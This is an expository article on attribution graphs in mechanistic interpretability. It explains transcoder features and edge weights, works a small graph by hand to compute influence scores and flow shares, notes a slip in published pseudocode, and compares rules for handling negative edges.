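# Attribution graphs and the share of influence that passes through intermediate features

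## What an attribution graph is and what its edges measure

An attribution graph shows how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, internal units called features, and the candidate outputs. Each arrow from one node to another has a number that measures how much the first node contributed to the second. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, use these graphs to find the intermediate steps between a prompt and its answer.

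In a small example from *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph for that completion, three main paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features active on "Digital", for instance, feed features that promote a D in the right slot of the acronym. Those feed a "say DAG" feature, which raises the score of the answer. The meaning of the numbers on the graph's edges depends on how the model is built and on how it is rewritten, which must happen before any graph can be made.

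### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. It then carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

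Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: an attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions (its attention pattern), applies a fixed linear transformation to the vectors there, and adds their weighted sum to the stream. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix; the units in the middle are its neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are

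$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. The equations leave out a normalisation step, which divides the vector by a measure of its own size before each part uses it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a further function turns them into probabilities for the next token.

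### Features in place of neurons

Neurons make poor nodes for a graph because a typical neuron fires on many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, sparse network to re-express the model's activity in terms of features, which are learned directions or units that are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person can name. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the small model GPT-2 that responds most to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Polish and other European surnames.

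The best-known network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a set of activations from a handful of active features. It finds nameable features but gives little help in measuring how they affect one another. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an autoencoder feature is usually a blend of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so anyone who wants to know how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it has to account for all of them. A gradient gives an approximate answer, but only for one input. If a Polish-surname feature drives some later feature on one sentence, the gradient doesn't show whether an English surname would have done the same.

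A transcoder gets round the problem by imitating the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly it fires, and when it fires it adds its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises $\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the squared error of the imitation plus a penalty on total activation that keeps most features at zero.

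A transcoder is still an MLP, only wider, with a nonlinearity in the middle. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* and answer that sparsity gives the transcoder's hidden units meanings that the MLP's neurons lack, so a graph can use them as nodes. Transcoder features also seem no harder to interpret than an autoencoder's. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's interpretable. This small sample from one layer of one model suggests parity but doesn't establish it.

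Transcoders come in two forms. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one MLP and writes its output to that layer only. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so that the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of every layer up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

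Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. CLTs give shorter graphs than PLTs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path through only Copenhagen features when they used PLTs; with a CLT, the path collapsed into features of layer 1. However, the CLT's causal structure differs from the model's. If the model really does pass the concept along from layer to layer, the shorter graph doesn't show this.

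### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with transcoder features gives a replacement model that runs on its own, though not very accurately. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and the replacement model built with it matched the original's top next token on 50% of a set of deliberately non-trivial prompts. Errors at one layer carry into the next and compound. To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, specific to a single prompt, in three steps.

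The first step in building an attribution graph is to replace the model's MLPs with features. In the original model, almost every route from an early feature to a late one would run through some MLP's nonlinear function, so doubling the early feature would not generally double its effect. After the replacement, the routes between two features that pass through no third feature contain only attention heads, normalisation and residual-stream additions.

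Attention and normalisation are nonlinear too. An attention pattern depends on the very vectors the head draws on, so a stronger source feature might shift the pattern as well as the content that passes through it; the normalisation denominator likewise changes with the vector it divides. So the researchers run the original model once on the prompt, record its attention patterns and denominators, and hold them at those values. An attention head then becomes a fixed weighted sum of fixed linear maps, and normalisation becomes division by a constant. (Freezing has a cost: the graph can trace what a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended there.)

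The last step adds the reconstruction error back. At every layer and token position, the transcoder's output differs from the true MLP output, and the local replacement model adds that difference as a constant. The other two steps already secure linearity, which the constant doesn't affect. Without the constant, activations would drift from the original model's, and the graph would be an exact breakdown of the wrong values.

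On the chosen prompt, the finished construction has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model. The only nonlinearity left is the one inside each feature, which decides whether the feature fires. Despite this exact match, the two systems can respond differently when disturbed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but may diverge from it further away.

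### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph represents this local replacement model with four types of node. An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt. A feature node stands for one feature active at one token position, so a feature that fires on three tokens gives three nodes. An error node stands for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain what produced the error. A logit node stands for one candidate next token.

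An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$, and for a source feature its weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The activation $a_s$ is how strongly the source fires on this prompt. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input per unit of source activation. If the source has activation 2 and $w_{s \to t}$ is 0.6, the edge weight is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A negative $w_{s \to t}$ gives a negative edge, meaning that the source lowers the target's input. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so their whole vector replaces the product of activation and decoder vector.

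For two PLT features at the same token position, with no attention head in between, $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector, up to the frozen normalisation factor. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that this dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt and only $a_s$ varies. When attention carries the signal between positions, the product also includes the head's matrix and its attention weight on this prompt. In general, $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all such linear routes, and for a CLT feature it also adds up the decoders for every layer between source and target.

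Because everything between features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number it computes before deciding whether to fire:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The corresponding formula in *Circuit Tracing* has $w$ where the surrounding text implies $A$. Transcoders with bias terms also add a constant. Suppose a feature receives 0.9 from a token, 1.2 and −0.4 from two earlier features, and 0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is the sum, 2.0. If that exceeds the feature's threshold, its activation is also 2.0, and the four edges account for all of it.

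Contributions to sums like these can be expressed as percentages of the total, as Ge and colleagues do for a GPT-2 feature that fires inside square brackets. They computed how much of its activation came from one earlier feature tied to the opening bracket. The share was 104.1% on one token and 314.2% on another, just after an inner pair of brackets had closed. A share can exceed 100% because negative contributions, here from a closing-bracket feature, reduce the total. Any measure that divides up influence therefore has to account for negative contributions.

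### Direct effects, indirect effects and ablation

A single edge measures the direct effect of a source on a target, which is the effect that doesn't pass through another feature. An indirect effect follows a path of two or more edges. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features have some direct connection to the "DAG" logit, but they contribute mostly through intermediate features that promote an A in its slot, then "DA", then "DAG".

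Each edge measures a linear effect, but Ge and colleagues note that indirect effects need not be linear, since each feature along the way has a gate that can close. If the feature above has a threshold of 1.0, removing the source that supplies 1.2 of its 2.0 pre-activation leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off. Everything downstream then loses an input of 2.0, although the edge was worth only 1.2. A chain of edges therefore provides only a guess, though often a reasonable one, about what removing a source would do.

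Researchers can check the guess by ablating a feature in the original model, which means setting its activity to zero, letting the rest of the computation run, and measuring what changes in later features or in the output. Because the graph describes the local replacement model, a result from the original model is a different kind of evidence. Ameisen and colleagues used such interventions on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the graph had one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

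In these experiments, the researchers often had to push features past zero, to negative multiples of their original activity, before the output changed much. They also kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions. Under that condition, a test of a direct edge between two features is almost certain to succeed, because it repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. The informative test is of indirect effects, such as whether suppressing feature A weakens feature C when A excites B and B excites C.

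### Where the method comes from

The main parts of the method date from 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues supplied the edge formula for transcoder features. Ge and colleagues independently built linear graphs under fixed attention. They treated reconstruction errors as uninterpretable starting points and removed them before analysis. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the method its present form, with cross-layer features, error nodes that stay in the graph, and pruning by influence on the output. Pruning is hard to avoid because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

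*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced a public library and an interactive website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate a graph. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which computes and prunes graphs for openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters and lets users intervene on features to test what they find. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to a model that takes images as well as text. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the slow work of labelling and grouping features, and uses 15 graphs from Hanna and colleagues as its test set.

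In a labelled graph, the "say DAG" feature sits between the words of the prompt and the answer. Other routes bypass it, including direct edges from the word features to the logit. How much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through this feature?

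## A small graph worked by hand: from edge weights to the share through one node

To calculate the share of influence that passes through a node, a researcher needs a measure of the strength of a whole path and a rule for which paths to count. Real graphs are far too large to work by hand, but a graph with six nodes is enough to show all the arithmetic. In this example, x1 and x2 are two tokens of a prompt, E is an error node, f and g are features, and y is the logit of the answer. Eight edges connect them.

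| Target | Edges into it | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| f | 3 from x1, 1 from E | 4 |
| g | 2 from x2, 2 from f | 4 |
| y | 2 from f, 4 from g, 1 from x2, 1 from E | 8 |

Every edge is positive, and neither feature has a threshold or a bias. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its activation, which is 4 for both f and g, and the edges into y add up to the logit, 8. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method numerically, tests this additivity in a toy network with eight layers of 96 features. The largest gap between a feature's pre-activation and the sum of its incoming edges was about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

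Two edges bypass both features, one from x2 to y and one from E to y. Only the first starts at a token, and it corresponds to the direct edges from word features to the logit in the acronym graph.

### From raw edges to fractions

The contribution of x1 to the logit through f is the fraction of f's activation that comes from x1, multiplied by the weight of the edge from f to y. The edge from x1 to f is 3 and f's activation is 4, so the fraction is 0.75. The edge from f to y is 2, so x1 contributes 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 logit units through f, or 1.5/8 = 0.1875 of the logit. Multiplying the raw edge weights would give 6, which is too high because the edge from f to y already includes f's whole activation.

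Ameisen and colleagues build this division into the graph's matrix. They first make all edges non-negative, either by taking absolute values or by setting negative edges to zero (a choice that matters in real graphs but changes nothing here). Then they scale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1:

$$A(t,s) = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}$$

The arrow still marks a raw edge. $A(t,s)$, with the target first, is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. For the small graph the fractions are:

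| Target | x1 | x2 | E | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The full matrix also has rows of zeros for x1, x2 and E, because nothing feeds those nodes, and a column of zeros for y, because y feeds nothing.

The strength of a path is the product of the fractions along it. For x1→f→y, this is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, the same number as before.

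Normalisation discards the size of a node's input. If f had received 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 3 and 1, its row would be the same. The size still matters through the edges that leave f, because each is proportional to f's activation. A barely active feature has weak outgoing edges, so it takes up a small share of the rows above it.

### Adding up all the paths

Two nodes can have several paths between them, so a measure of total influence has to add them up. Matrix multiplication does this. The entry of $A^2$ for target $t$ and source $s$ is

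$$A^2(t,s) = \sum_k A(t,k)\,A(k,s)$$

which runs over every possible intermediate node $k$ and sums the strengths of all two-edge paths. In the same way, $A^3$ holds the three-edge paths. The indirect influence matrix is the sum over all lengths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Despite its name, the matrix includes the direct edges, in the first term. Only the row for y matters for the logit, and it builds up as follows:

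| Paths into y | x1 | x2 | E | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge ($A$) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Two edges ($A^2$) | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three edges ($A^3$) | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| All paths ($B$) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last line gives the influence scores on y. Half of f's score comes from its direct edge to the logit and half from the path through g. Counting only direct edges would make g look twice as influential as f, although their total influence is the same.

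The series stops after three terms. An attribution graph has no cycles, since every edge runs from an earlier point in the computation to a later one, so no path can be longer than the longest chain of nodes. Here that chain is x1→f→g→y (or the same chain from E), and $A^4$ contains only zeros. Mathematicians call such a matrix nilpotent. It follows that

$$(I-A)(I+A+A^2+A^3) = I - A^4 = I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of the first, and subtracting $I$ leaves the closed form that Ameisen and colleagues use:

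$$B = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Infinite series of this kind, called Neumann series, usually need a condition to guarantee that they converge. *SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to edit facts stored in language models, gives the same closed form for a matrix whose norm is below 1. If the norm is the largest row sum, a normalised attribution graph doesn't meet this condition, because its rows sum to exactly 1. The series still converges because it has only finitely many nonzero terms. In the toy network of *One Nonlinearity Left*, a graph of 306 active nodes, the powers of $A$ became zero exactly when the exponent reached the number of layers.

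Inverting the matrix gives the influence between every pair of nodes. For the scores on one logit, it is enough to work backwards from y, whose own score is 1. Each node's score is then the sum, over the nodes it feeds, of the edge fraction times the score of the node at the other end:

- g: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- f: 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5
- x1: 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375
- x2: 0.125 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375
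- E: 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25

### A random walk from the answer back to the prompt

The scores have a reading that makes most of their properties easy to see. Start at y and step back to one of its inputs at random, choosing each with a probability equal to its fraction in the table: g half of the time, f a quarter of the time, x2 or E an eighth each. From the new node, step back again by the same rule, and stop at a node that has no inputs. (The model itself does nothing random here. The walk is only a way to keep the accounts.)

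The probability that the walk takes a particular path is the product of the fractions along it, which is the path's strength. A node's influence score is the sum of the strengths of all paths from it to y. Because the graph has no cycles, a walk can't visit the same node twice, so this sum is the probability that the walk visits the node. The score of 0.5 for f means that a walk from the answer has a 50% chance of passing through f.

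Every walk ends at exactly one of x1, x2 and E, so their scores sum to 1 (0.375 + 0.375 + 0.25). Adding the scores of f and g would count some walks more than once, because a walk that visits f goes on to x1 or E and may have come through g.

So 75% of walks end at a prompt token and 25% at the error node. The 75% is the graph's replacement score, which a later section covers.

### Influence score and flow share

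An influence score counts every path from a node to the logit, regardless of where the node's own activity came from. A quarter of f's input is unexplained reconstruction error, and the score of 0.5 includes what f passes on from that error to the answer.

The question about the acronym feature was narrower, since it concerned the influence of the *prompt*. To answer it, count only paths that start at tokens, and ask what fraction of their total strength runs through the chosen node. Call this fraction the node's flow share. In the small graph four paths start at tokens:

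| Path | Strength | Passes through |
|---|---|---|
| x2→y | 0.125 | neither feature |
| x1→f→y | 0.1875 | f |
| x2→g→y | 0.25 | g |
| x1→f→g→y | 0.1875 | f and g |

The path weights sum to 0.75. The two paths through f contribute 0.375, so the flow share of f is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. The two paths through g contribute 0.4375, so its flow share is 0.4375/0.75 = 0.583.

Listing paths is hopeless in a real graph, where their number grows explosively with depth, but $B$ already contains what the calculation needs. Any path from a token $e$ through a feature $m$ to y consists of a path from $e$ to $m$ and a path from $m$ to y, and the strengths of the two parts multiply. Summing over both parts gives

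$$\text{flow share}(m) = \frac{B(y,m)\,\sum_e B(m,e)}{\sum_e B(y,e)}$$

where $e$ runs over the tokens. The factor $\sum_e B(m,e)$ is the fraction of $m$'s own input that traces back to tokens. It is 0.75 for f. For g it is 0.875, because half of g's input comes straight from x2 and the other half comes from f. The formula then returns 0.5 × 0.75/0.75 = 0.5 for f and 0.5 × 0.875/0.75 = 0.583 for g.

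In terms of the walk, the flow share is the probability that a walk visited $m$, given that it ends at a token. Features f and g have equal influence scores, and g has the larger flow share only because more of its input traces back to the prompt. A feature's flow share is higher than its influence score when the fraction of its input that traces back to the prompt is larger than the same fraction for the logit, and lower when it is smaller. For f, both fractions happen to be 0.75, so its flow share equals its influence score.

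The flow share divides by the explained part, so it also doesn't show how small that part is. Suppose the transcoder reconstructed the last layers badly and the edge from E to y were 9 instead of 1. The logit would be 16, the influence scores of f and g would both fall to 0.25, and only 37.5% of walks would end at a token. The flow shares would still be 0.5 and 0.583, because the additional error weakens every token path in the same proportion. A reader therefore also needs the replacement score to tell whether a flow share of 58% describes most of a model's computation on a prompt or a small fraction of it.

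### Sets of features and double counting

Researchers usually group features with similar roles into a supernode and treat it as one unit, as with the several features for the word "Digital" in the acronym graph. Adding the members' shares overstates the group's share when a path passes through more than one member, because the sum counts that path more than once. For f and g, the sum counts the path x1→f→g→y twice and comes to 0.5 + 0.583 = 1.083, which is more than the total influence of 1.

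It is easier to count the paths that *avoid* the set and subtract. Only x2→y avoids both f and g, with a strength of 0.125, so

$$\text{flow share}(\{f,g\}) = 1 - \frac{0.125}{0.75} = 0.833$$

Subtracting the doubly counted path gives the same result, since 0.1875/0.75 = 0.25 and 1.083 − 0.25 = 0.833. This works well enough for two features, but with fifty, the corrections for pairs, triples and so on become unmanageable. Subtracting from 1 still takes only one more calculation, which is to recompute the influence of the tokens on y with the rows and columns of the chosen features set to zero in $A$, and compare it with the original total.

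The remaining entries must keep their old values. Normalising again after deleting f and g would give each of y's two remaining inputs a fraction of 0.5. The tokens would then seem to have an influence of 0.5 without the features, and the set's share would come out as 0.333.

Double counting is likely to be worst in the groups of features that researchers care about most. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other, so edges run between them and many paths pass through several members. The chain of Copenhagen features they found with per-layer transcoders is an extreme case. If every path through a chain of seven features passes through all of them, each feature has the same flow share as the whole chain, and adding the seven shares gives seven times the right answer.

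### What the scores of all nodes add up to

The influence scores of all nodes don't sum to 1 either. In the small graph, the sum is 0.375 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. Each score is the probability that a walk visits that node, so the sum is the average number of nodes a walk visits after leaving y. Every step leads to one new node, so the sum is also the average number of steps, or the mean path length.

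We can check this using the walk lengths. A quarter of walks take one step (y to x2 or E), half take two, and a quarter take three, so the average length is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.0.

Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's complexity with a similar quantity. They count only paths that start at tokens, and record how much of the tokens' influence arrives by paths of at most one edge, at most two edges, and so on. In the small graph, the cumulative figures are 0.125, 0.5625 and 0.75, or 17%, 75% and 100% of the tokens' total influence, and the mean path length is 2.08. In the 18-layer research model, graphs made with their largest cross-layer transcoder had an average path length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 for graphs made with per-layer transcoders.

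Several methods use the sum as a denominator. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, prunes its transcoder graphs by keeping the smallest set of top nodes whose influence reaches 80% of the total. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports the fraction of total graph influence carried by features that appear in the graphs for two different entities with the same role. These fractions divide one sum of node scores by another, so they can differ from the share of influence that passes through the nodes. In the small graph, f and g together hold only 50% of the summed scores, while 83% of the tokens' influence passes through at least one of them.

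A share of summed scores also depends on how finely the transcoder divides the computation. Suppose a different transcoder split g into two features in series, so that g feeds g′ and only g′ feeds the logit. The new feature raises the sum by 0.5 to 2.5, so f's share of the total falls from 25% to 20%, even though its influence score and flow share are both still 0.5. For the same reason, these fractions aren't comparable between graphs made with cross-layer and per-layer transcoders.

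### When the score equals the effect of removing the feature

The numbers so far describe only the graph. Ablating a feature measures what Hanna and colleagues call its total effect, the combined change through all pathways. In the small graph, the influence score predicts this effect exactly.

Setting f to zero removes its contribution of 2 to g and leaves the 2 from x2, so g's activation falls from 4 to 2. Each unit of g's activation adds one unit to the logit, so g's edge to y falls from 4 to 2. The logit also loses f's direct contribution of 2, leaving 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Ablating f therefore lowers the logit from 8 to 4, and the fraction lost, 0.5, equals f's influence score.

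It's no coincidence. In this graph a node's total input equals its activation, so each fraction is $A(t,s) = a_s w_{s\to t}/a_t$, where $a$ is an activation and $w_{s\to t}$ the effect per unit of the source. When these fractions multiply along a path, every intermediate activation appears once above the line and once below, and cancels. For a path $m \to k \to y$,

$$\frac{a_k\,w_{k\to y}}{a_y}\cdot\frac{a_m\,w_{m\to k}}{a_k} = \frac{a_m\,w_{m\to k}\,w_{k\to y}}{a_y}$$

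The numerator equals the drop in the logit along this path when $a_m$ goes to zero. Summing over all paths gives the feature's total effect as a fraction of the logit.

The flow share does not have this property. Ablating g also removes 4 of the 8 logit units, which matches its influence score of 0.5 but not its flow share of 0.583. The flow share is the proportion of the 6 logit units tracing back to tokens that pass through g, which is 3.5/6 = 0.583. For the set of both features, the counterpart of the influence score is the probability that a walk visits at least one of them, which is 0.75.

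| | Visited by | Share of summed scores | Flow share | Logit lost on ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 50% of walks | 25% | 50% | 4 of 8 |
| g | 50% of walks | 25% | 58.3% | 4 of 8 |
| f and g together | 75% of walks | 50% | 83.3% | 6 of 8 |

The score equals the effect only under conditions that real graphs seldom meet. All edges must be positive, because with a negative edge the sum of absolute values exceeds the node's net input, and the activations no longer cancel. No part of a node's input may come from outside the graph, which rules out bias terms. The ablation must not switch any feature on or off. If g had a threshold of 3, it would switch off when its input fell to 2, and the effect of removing f would be 6 units instead of 4. Attention patterns, normalisation denominators and reconstruction errors must also stay frozen, as in the local replacement model.

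The graph also has to be complete. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes trace only the most influential nodes back to their inputs and count the rest as errors. If g were untraced, the graph would omit the path from f through g, and f would have a score of 0.25 even though ablating it would still remove half of the logit.

### Several candidate answers

A model rarely puts all its probability on one token. Hanna and colleagues' library traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Ameisen and colleagues found that fewer than three tokens were usually enough to reach 95%. Each token's logit has its own row in $B$, and a node's overall influence score is the average of its entries in these rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

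Suppose the small graph has a second logit, y′, which takes a quarter of its input from f and three quarters from x2. The model gives y a probability of 0.72 and y′ a probability of 0.24, so their normalized weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The score of f becomes 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375. Feature g has no path to y′, so its score drops to 0.375.

To get the flow share, we average over the logits in both the numerator and the denominator. This gives 0.328/0.797 = 0.41 for f and also 0.41 for g. Computing a separate share for each logit and then averaging gives 0.425 for f, because an average of ratios isn't the same as a ratio of averages. Adding one runner-up token has lowered g's share from 58% to 41% without changing how the model produces y. Two flow shares are comparable only if they are computed over the same set of logits.

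An average over logits also can't distinguish a feature that favours one candidate from a feature that raises all of them equally, leaving the probabilities unchanged. To explain why the model preferred one token to another, researchers can use Hanna and colleagues' library to trace back from the difference between the two logits.

### A slip in the published pseudocode

Anyone who implements these scores from the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues print for pruning will run into a problem with the last multiplication. A comment in the code defines `A[j, i]` as the weight from i to j, and the code normalises rows, so the target comes first, as it does above. It then computes the scores as `B` times a column of logit weights $w$. The entry of that product for a node $n$ is

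$$\sum_t B(n,t)\,w_t$$

where $t$ runs over the logits. This adds up paths *from* the logits *to* the node. No edge leaves a logit, so the result is zero for every node, and the code then divides zero by zero when it turns the sorted scores into cumulative fractions. The correct product is $B^{\mathsf T}w$, with the matrix transposed, which is also what the paper's prose describes: a weighted average of the rows of $B$ that belong to the logits.

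A later step of the same pseudocode shows that the error is in the multiplication, not the comment. To score edges, the code multiplies each row of `A` by the influence of that row's node. This step is meant to weight each edge by the influence of its target, which it does only if rows are targets.

Swapping the indices throughout works equally well. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, puts the source first, normalises columns instead of rows, and reads a node's score from the target's column of $B$, so it needs no transpose. Under either convention, the scores of the tokens and error nodes in an unpruned graph without bias terms should sum to the total weight of the logits, which gives a quick check on a program's output. That total is 1 for a single logit with weight 1, and 0.96 for the two candidates above if the program uses their raw probabilities.

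## The same graph under other rules for dividing the credit

Every edge in the worked graph was positive, so the treatment of negative edges did not affect the result. It would matter if the edge from x2 to g were 6 instead of 2 and the edge from f to g were −2 instead of 2.

| Target | Edges into it | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 from x1, 1 from E | 4 | 4 |
| g | 6 from x2, −2 from f | 4 | 8 |
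| y | 2 from f, 4 from g, 1 from x2, 1 from E | 8 | 8 |

The activations of f and g are still 4, and the logit is still 8, but f now has two opposite effects. It adds 2 to the logit directly, and it lowers g by 2, which lowers the logit by 2. Setting f to zero removes the direct 2 but raises g from 4 to 6, so the logit stays at 8.

### Absolute values, clamping and signed sums

The influence score of f is its direct fraction of y, 0.25, plus half of its fraction of g, because g supplies half of y. The fraction of g that comes from f depends on how the rule treats the minus sign.

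| Treatment of negative edges | Fraction of g from x2 | Fraction of g from f | Influence score of f | Flow share of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 36% |
| Set them to zero (clamping) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Keep the signs | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0% |

Ameisen and colleagues allow either taking absolute values or clamping negative weights to zero, and their pseudocode takes absolute values. Either way, the fractions are non-negative and sum to 1, so a node's influence score is still the probability that a random walk from the answer visits it, but the score may no longer match the effect of removing the node.

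With absolute values, the score measures how much f acts on the computation in either direction, whereas with clamping it measures only how much f supports it. If f loses its direct edge to y and keeps only the −2 into g, the logit is 6 and f only lowers it. The score for f is then 0.167 with absolute values, 0 with clamping and −0.333 with signs. Removing f would raise the logit by a third, from 6 to 8, so only the signed score has the right size and direction.

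Absolute values are clearly better than clamping for pruning. Clamping gives a score of zero to a feature that only suppresses others, so the pruned graph would leave it out. Absolute values keep the feature, but its score then counts suppression of the answer as influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use the absolute size of the ablation effect when they compare influence with ablation.

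### Keeping the signs

In this graph the signed score equals the effect of ablation, because the activations cancel when we divide by a node's net input, but not when we use absolute values. Keeping the signs still leaves out some of f's influence. The signed score of zero for f shows only that removing f would leave y unchanged. It doesn't show that f reduces g by a third, or that blocking only the edge from f to g would raise the logit by 2.

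Signed fractions can also exceed 100%, as with the bracket feature in GPT-2. If the edge from f to g were −6 and the edge from x2 to g were 10, g would still be 4 and y would still be 8. But f would score −0.5 and x2 would score 1.375, or 137.5%. The scores of x1, x2 and E would still sum to 1, but a reader who saw only x2's score couldn't tell how much the graph subtracts elsewhere.

The worst trouble comes when a node's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because every fraction then has a tiny denominator. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, ran into this with UNPACK, a method that traces signed credit backwards through a model's own attention heads and MLPs, without a transcoder. At each step it divides a component's credit among the inputs $r_i$ in proportion to $r_i/\sum_j r_j$. Near-cancellation can inflate these fractions by orders of magnitude,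 and the inflation compounds over many layers. UNPACK therefore replaces the denominator with

$$D = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\cdot\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\ \beta\sum_i |r_i|\Big)$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets a minimum for the denominator, equal to $\beta$ times the sum of absolute values, which replaces the net sum when the net sum is smaller. For g in the changed graph, the net sum is 4 and the absolute sum is 8. With $\beta = 0.8$, the value Chen and colleagues use, the denominator becomes 6.4. The fraction from x2 is then 0.94 and the fraction from f is −0.31, so f's score rises from 0 to 0.094. The two fractions now sum to 0.625, so more than a third of g's credit is left unassigned.

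A test on GPT-2 small shows how much the floor matters. Chen and colleagues varied $\beta$ on ten prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice", and measured the credit at the correct name as a percentage of all positive credit. The average was −0.6% without a floor, 21.9% at $\beta = 0.1$, 32.1% at 0.8 and 42.2% at 2. The ranking was steadier, and from $\beta = 0.2$ upwards the correct name had more credit than either mention of the other name on all ten prompts. This supports using such scores to rank tokens, but the percentages depend heavily on $\beta$, which isn't part of the model.

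Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a small denominator at the logit itself may not be meaningful either. Chen and colleagues measure the answer's logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, or relative to the logit of one rival token. Each choice gives a different total, and therefore different signed shares.

### Path coefficients and the proportion mediated

Multiplying along paths dates to around 1920, when the geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causes with a number on each arrow, which he called a path coefficient. The coefficient is how many standard deviations the effect changes when the cause changes by one standard deviation and the other causes stay fixed. To find how strongly one variable acts on another, Wright multiplied the coefficients along each path between them and added the products.

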